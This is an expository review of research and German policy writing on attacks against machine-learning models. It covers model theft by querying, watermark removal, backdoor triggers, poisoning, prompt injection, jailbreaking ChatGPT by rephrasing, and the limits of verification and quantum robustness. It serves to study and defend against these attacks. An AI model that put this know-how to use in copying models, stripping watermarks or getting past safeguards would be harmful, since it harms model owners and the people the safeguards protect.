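*A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* (Boenisch, 2020) describes how customers who buy access to a model can copy it. The attacker collects unlabelled data similar to the model's training data, sends it to the model as queries, and uses the answers as labels to train a surrogate. Some attackers want a surrogate that does the same job well, while others want it to copy the original's mistakes too. Boenisch worked at AISEC and was also affiliated with the Free University of Berlin. Her paper reviews other researchers' methods and reports no new experiments.

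Since a useful model has to answer queries, preventing every theft may be impossible. A watermark helps the owner recognise a stolen copy. Some schemes write a string of bits into the model's parameters, but the owner then needs access to a suspect model's parameters to check it. Other schemes use a backdoor. The owner trains the model to give unusual answers to secret trigger inputs, and can later send these inputs to a suspect model through its public interface.

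If the triggers are 100 abstract images with labels drawn at random from ten classes, an unrelated model will match about 10 of the labels by chance, and an exact copy will match nearly all of them. A copy that a thief has altered may match 60. The owner has to decide how many matches are enough to suspect theft, setting the number low enough to catch altered copies but high enough to avoid incriminating an honest competitor.

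A match suggests that the model is a copy, but it does not show who owned the original. To show that, the owner has to tie the watermark to their identity, for example with a digital signature. Otherwise a thief can claim ownership by adding a second watermark or by searching the model for inputs that happen to behave like triggers. To find out which customer leaked a model, the owner also needs to give each customer a differently marked copy.

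Boenisch sorted attacks on watermarks into five classes, in which a thief detects the watermark, suppresses the model's reaction to the triggers, forges a claim to ownership, overwrites the watermark or removes it. Training the model a little further or cutting out parameters that contribute little can be enough to remove it. Both are routine steps in adapting a model, so a watermark may disappear without anyone attacking it.

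Copying a model by querying it can also fail to copy the watermark. If the triggers are unrelated to the model's real task, the thief's queries won't include anything like them, and the surrogate may never learn the unusual answers. One remedy is to train the model to use the same features for the triggers and for ordinary inputs, so that removing the watermark damages the model. But according to the review, this training takes 150–200% of the original amount of data, which would be a heavy burden for a large model.

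When an owner checks a suspect model by sending it the triggers, whoever runs it gets a copy of them and can train the model to answer them normally, so each set may work only once. Another scheme uses adversarial examples as triggers and trains the model to classify them correctly. Adversarial training does much the same thing, so a competitor who used it only to harden a model could be mistaken for a thief. Nearly all the schemes in the review dealt with image classifiers, mostly on small research datasets.

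The Federal Office for Information Security suggests a more active defence, looking for queries unlike the original training data, since these may come from somebody copying the model. This could catch a careless attacker, but the attacker Boenisch describes already has data similar to the training set, so their queries would look like any customer's.

### How much a guarantee can cover

Tests only show that particular attacks have failed, so the Federal Office for Information Security also considers mathematical proof. Complete verification can prove that no change to a particular input within a given limit alters the model's answer. In 2022, it worked for networks with up to about 10,000 neurons and six layers, or about 100,000 neurons after specially adapted training. Faster approximate methods handled about 100,000 neurons and ten layers, but gave weaker guarantees.

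A third method, randomised smoothing, works for networks of any size. It adds random noise to an input many times and takes the model's most common answer. Its guarantee holds only with high probability and applies to the smoothed version of the model, which may behave differently from the original. Very few methods offered any guarantee against poisoning. The Federal Office recommends trusted sources, checks for unusual training examples, extra training on clean data and a combination of different defences. It concedes that nobody can properly vet the enormous datasets that developers collect from the web, such as those used to train large language models.

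### Quantum models

Some physicists hoped that quantum computers would make classifiers harder to fool. A quantum classifier encodes its input in qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, applies a series of adjustable operations and measures the result. In *Benchmarking Adversarially Robust Quantum Machine Learning at Scale*, West and colleagues (2022) simulated such classifiers and found them resilient to adversarial examples made for classical networks. They thought the quantum models had learned more meaningful features.

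In *A Comparative Analysis of Adversarial Robustness for Quantum and Classical Machine Learning*, Wendlinger, Tscharke and Debus (2024) tested this with a purpose-built dataset of 1,200 small images. All three worked in AISEC's Quantum Security Technologies group, and Wendlinger was also at TUM. Each image shows a horizontal bar, a plus sign or one of two shapes in between, so adding or removing a bar turns one class into another. A good model should be vulnerable only to changes where such a bar would go.

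They compared two simulated quantum classifiers with two classical networks. One quantum classifier used amplitude encoding, which loads the whole image into the quantum state at once. The other used re-upload encoding, which feeds the pixels in repeatedly between the adjustable operations and is more practical on existing hardware. One classical network was an ordinary image classifier. The other was a Fourier network, which added up sine and cosine waves, imitating the mathematics of the re-upload model.

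All four models were almost perfectly accurate on unaltered images and did badly when attacked directly. Attacks made for the Fourier network also worked on the re-upload model, lowering its accuracy by about 50 percentage points when each pixel changed by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Attacks did not transfer between the amplitude model and the others in either direction. West and colleagues had used amplitude encoding, so their result may be due more to the encoding than to quantum computing in general. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Quantum and Classical AI Security* concludes that quantum models are not inherently more robust than classical ones.

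To harden the re-upload model, Wendlinger and colleagues penalised large encoding weights during training. This lowers the model's Lipschitz bound, a number L for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖

holds for any two inputs x and y. It limits how far the output f can move when the input changes. For the linear classifier above, L is the square root of 2² + 1², or about 2.24. The input (1, 1) has a score of 0.5, so no change shorter than 0.5 ÷ 2.24, or about 0.22, can alter its class.

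| Model | L after 20 rounds of training | L after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Re-upload, no penalty | 73.11 | 106.33 |
| Re-upload, weak penalty | 18.18 | 19.77 |
| Re-upload, stronger penalty | 13.50 | 11.83 |
| Fourier network | 25.38 | – |
| Ordinary image classifier | 20.24 | – |

The penalty increased the re-upload model's resistance to attacks made for the Fourier network and stopped longer training from making it more vulnerable. As a side effect, attacks made for the hardened quantum models worked better against the Fourier network, probably because the hardened models relied on the same meaningful features.

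The lower bounds are useful for comparing models but guarantee little. Changing all 256 pixels by 0.1 moves the input a straight-line distance of 1.6. Even with L = 11.83, the bound would allow the output to move by almost 19, far more than class probabilities can vary. The evidence for better protection therefore comes from the attacks, which covered 100 very simple images.

Quantum models may still have advantages in some settings. Dowling, West and Southwell (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Quantum Classifiers*, proved that quantum models withstand weak changes to inputs that resemble the training data, and some attacks confined to a small part of the system. These proofs depend on specific conditions and don't conflict with AISEC's finding that an attack can transfer from a classical model to a quantum one.

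Fraunhofer AISEC's listed publications for 2025 and 2026 include a model of the stages of an attack on quantum machine learning and a study of how well quantum anomaly detectors withstand noise and attacks. At the 2026 European Symposium on Security and Privacy, Wendlinger, Kowatsch, Böttinger and Sperl also presented a method that uses language models' internal representations to steer them towards secure code.

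## How Eckert has explained the problem to government and the public

Little of what Eckert has told government and the public about AI concerns attacks on machine-learning models. She covers them most fully in a joint paper from June 2025. Her own articles and interviews are mostly about other subjects, and some of the plainest warnings come from colleagues or unsigned institute texts.

### The 2019 white paper

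Plattform Lernende Systeme is Germany's national network of AI experts. Eckert joined its working group on IT security, privacy, law and ethics in 2017, according to Plattform Lernende Systeme (2025). Eight other members of the group published a white paper on AI and IT security in April 2019. Eckert did not co-write it, so it is evidence only of what her colleagues were telling politicians.

In *Künstliche Intelligenz und IT-Sicherheit*, Müller-Quade and seven co-authors described attacks on a model's predictions, on its training and on the privacy of its data. Stickers on a stop sign had kept a car's vision system from recognising the sign. A backdoor could make a car steer the wrong way in particular situations. Carefully chosen queries to a system that recommends drug doses could reveal patients' genetic traits. They also described a hypothetical case in which blackmailers manipulate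 an AI system and demand a ransom for restoring it.

The eight wrote that researchers had taken up these problems only in recent years, though Eckert's own chair had published its label-flip attack seven years earlier. They called for more research on hardening, tests with automatically generated unusual inputs, learning methods that protect personal data, and models that can explain their decisions. They also wanted every AI system to have a technical fallback in case it failed or came under attack. In the chapter on attacks they wrote that security-critical uses of AI require special care, but in the recommendations they wrote only that such uses "possibly" do.

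### An interview about ChatGPT

In early 2023, Eckert gave an interview together with Nicolas Müller, who had led the study on poisoned warfarin data. Fraunhofer AISEC published the interview as *ChatGPT*, without identifying who gave each answer. They discussed ChatGPT almost entirely as a tool for criminals, who could use it to write phishing emails and simple malware or to get advice on an attack.

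One remark concerns an attack on the model itself. The two pointed out that users can get around ChatGPT's rules against writing attack code by phrasing their questions cleverly. They mentioned this because it helps criminals, and did not discuss how a developer might prevent it or mention poisoned training data.

### The June 2025 paper

The Wissenschaftliche Arbeitsgruppe Nationaler Cyber-Sicherheitsrat (2025) is a group of seven experts who advise Germany's National Cyber Security Council from a research perspective. Eckert is listed as the main author of its paper on generative AI and cybersecurity. Müller-Quade is also a member of the group.

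The group writes that generative AI is already built into office software and industrial plants, and that many automatic actions depend on its output. Attackers can therefore target it, and the group describes the damage that a deliberately manipulated system could do as foreseeable and "very critical". The group does not discuss this class of risk further, on the grounds that researchers and developers have been working on the deliberate manipulation of AI for some time.

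The group divides the risks of generative AI into risks from individual use, attacks that AI generates, and attacks that AI helps prepare. Under individual use, it lists prompt injection, inference attacks and training-data poisoning, and warns about third-party datasets, pretrained models and plug-ins. It also notes that attackers can manipulate a model through its ability to learn from a few examples, and that they could make a security assistant recommend unsafe settings.

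The omission is easiest to defend as a decision about scope, in which the group left out older attacks, such as those on image classifiers, and kept the ones that matter for language models. The paper is eleven pages long, addresses politicians and concentrates on what generative AI has changed. The group wrote that researchers were working on manipulation and did not claim that they had solved it. Engineers already had longer guides, such as the one from the Federal Office for Information Security.

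This explanation does not fit poisoning well, since poisoning is one of the oldest attacks in the field and Eckert herself published papers on it in 2012 and 2015. In the paper, the group also ranks attacks on models low, placing them under individual use and writing that the other two categories are the central ones for cybersecurity as a whole. In the entry on prompt injection, the group turns immediately to employees who type company secrets into a chatbot, which is carelessness rather than an attack. A minister who read this could easily conclude that criminals using AI are the main danger and that experts have the problem of manipulated models under control.

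Existing defences do not solve the problem. *KI in der IT-Sicherheit* (2025), a set of slides from the German research network DFN, lists adversarial training and added noise as protection for image recognition, but adds that a basic weakness remains and that the attack methods carry over to language models. The Cyberagentur, a federal agency that funds security research, began the fourth phase of a programme on robust machine learning in January 2026. According to its *AI training under fire* (2026), three groups of researchers are working on how to secure the training of AI systems. The agency's continued funding suggests that the problem is still unsolved.

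The group probably meant to limit its scope, but the reason it gave is poor. Long research on a problem doesn't mean anyone has solved it.

### Testing, certification and proof

The working group takes manipulation more seriously in the paper's third recommendation, where it asks for new ways to test how well generative AI withstands attacks, along with catalogues of criteria and certificates.

The recommendation is to extend penetration tests to AI, so that testers attack a system to uncover manipulation. AISEC already offers such tests to companies. The recommendation does not specify how strong the test attacks should be, though a certificate's value depends on their strength. A certificate based on a fixed list of attacks could become outdated as quickly as the early test results of AISEC's detector, DLA.

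The group also wants certification to be continuous, since AI systems change often. An ordinary certificate covers one version of a product. Further training changes a model's parameters, and a new document in a connected database can change the model's answers without changing its parameters. Either change could invalidate earlier test results, so the tests have to be automatic and cheap enough to repeat. Philippe Krajsic, a research officer at the Cyberagentur, likewise calls AI security "an ongoing monitoring task" throughout a system's life.

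The group recommends mathematical proof for the most critical components. It names Coq and Isabelle/HOL, which check proofs step by step; TLA+, a language for describing a system so that software can search its possible states for errors; and Marabou, a tool for verifying neural networks.

Proofs about neural networks are hard because there are so many cases to check. In many networks, a neuron outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive neurons, the network is a linear function, so a program can check whether a permitted input leads to a wrong answer. But 20 neurons allow about a million patterns, and for 10,000 neurons the number of patterns has more than 3,000 digits. Verification tools can rule out most patterns without checking each one, but the work still grows quickly with the size of the network.

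The group admits that scaling and automating these methods is a major challenge. The largest ordinary networks that could be completely verified in 2022 had about 10,000 neurons in six layers, or roughly 14 million weights if the layers are equally large and fully connected. The group puts GPT-3, which it already calls outdated, at about 175 billion parameters, more than 10,000 times as many.

Researchers are also extending proofs to cover training. Theobald (2025), in *Robust Machine Learning with Tobias Lorenz*, presents FullCert, a tool that can prove a model secure against manipulated data both in training and in use. Any such proof needs an exact definition of "secure". For images, it can mean that no alteration below a certain size changes how the model classifies the image. It is much harder to write a formula for a language model that should follow its user's instructions but ignore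 those hidden in an email.

The group wants to verify basic components and the procedures for adapting a model, rather than seek a proof for a whole language model. It aims to build a "chain of trust", in which each checked part gives grounds for trusting the next. Such proofs could cover the software that loads a model or controls access to its data, but developers would still depend largely on tests for the model itself.

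### Would specialised models be safer?

The paper mainly proposes that Germany develop specialised models. The group argues that large general models are expensive and often become outdated within months, while German companies and authorities have valuable data of their own. Models trained on such data for a single industry or administrative task would need fewer resources, be easier to control and reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. The group writes that experts agree on the value of this approach, but cites none.

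Eckert made the same case herself at a conference in September 2025, where she said Germany should "invest primarily in domain-specific AI", according to Plattform Lernende Systeme's *KI & WIR*. She also called for secure and trustworthy AI ecosystems, a term that in the June paper covers everything needed to train and run a model, from the data to the cloud servers.

This is mainly an argument about the economy and political independence. The security benefit depends on the attack.

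Specialisation helps against poisoning because people can check a small, well-documented dataset but not a large part of the web. However, each false record has more effect in a small dataset. The warfarin models were highly specialised, and a small share of poisoned records still made most of them clearly less accurate. The group also suggests building on existing open-source models, but users of those models have no control over the original training data and could inherit a backdoor.

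Prompt injection remains possible because a specialised language model still receives its instructions and the material it works on as text. The group recommends connecting models to a database of checked documents and having them retrieve information from it as they answer. This makes answers easier to trace, but anyone who can add a document to the database can add text to the model's input.

Inference attacks could even become more harmful, because a specialised model's training data, such as hospital files, may be far more sensitive than public web pages.

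A specialised model limits what a successful attacker can reach. If a model only sorts maintenance reports, an attacker who fools it can only cause reports to be sorted badly. When companies use different models, one attack is also less likely to work on all of them, unless the companies all start from the same open model, which an attacker can download and use as a stand-in when designing attacks. Specialisation seems to limit damage more than it prevents attacks, with poisoning as a partial exception.

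Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, a security researcher at TU Darmstadt and another member of the platform, told The Decoder in the interview *Does AI need a new cybersecurity mindset?* that AI systems are fragile because they depend so heavily on data, which makes them easy to manipulate covertly. He was speaking about AI in general, but a specialised model depends on its data just as much.

### AISEC's page on generative AI

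The institute also has a public web page on the subject, *GenAI*. It repeats much of the June 2025 paper, including the list of risks, but it is unsigned, so its additions are the institute's words, not Eckert's.

The page covers how companies protect their models more fully than the paper does. Anthropic trains its model to judge its own output by ethical principles. Microsoft offers filters for incoming prompts, OpenAI has experts attack its systems, and Google filters before, during and after a response. According to the institute, none of these measures makes a system completely secure, and targeted attacks on leading models have had success rates of "up to 100 percent".

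The page cites no study for this figure, so readers can't tell which models the researchers attacked, what they counted as a success or how many attempts they allowed. The number of attempts alone can greatly change the result. If an attack works one time in ten and each try is independent, an attacker has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries. "Up to" also means that 100% is the highest result, not the typical one. The page's only concrete example is Microsoft's Bing Chat, which behaved in unexpected ways in February 2023. This example is old, and the page does not attribute the behaviour to an attack.

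The page also lists the institute's current projects. In AIgenCY, which the federal research ministry funds, researchers and companies study how generative AI affects cybersecurity. SuKI covers the use of AI for security and ways to check the security of AI. AISEC works with technology companies through the Coalition for Secure AI, an international initiative led by the standards body OASIS Open, on shared methods and tools for developing and using AI securely.

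### Speeches and interviews as acatech president

As president of acatech, Eckert has spoken mostly about innovation policy. In *Innovation policy* (Eckert, 2026), an opinion piece for an engineering magazine, she discusses the German government's plan to spend €18 billion on high technology by 2029. She names AI as one of the fields that could produce breakthroughs and asks for more computing capacity and easier access to data, but does not mention attacks on models.

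Eckert came closer to the subject in *Das ganze Innovations-Ökosystem braucht einen Ruck* (2026), a February interview with Akademie Aktuell, the magazine of the Bavarian Academy of Sciences. She said that absolute security does not exist because any system people can use can also be attacked. The priority, she said, is to contain an attack, isolate the affected parts, and shut down and restart systems in a controlled way. She was discussing power supplies, transport and hospitals and did not apply this reasoning to AI models, though it would also support giving them narrow tasks and limited powers.

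In June 2026, Eckert chaired a meeting of the platform's steering committee in Berlin, with the federal research minister present. According to Plattform Lernende Systeme (2026), she spoke about the structure of the government's AI roadmap and how its measures depend on one another. Sadeghi gave the talk on security. He warned that AI creates new routes of attack and that its robustness and control become more important as it enters critical infrastructure. In the discussion afterwards, participants called for more attention to new attack scenarios in research and in what the platform tells the public.
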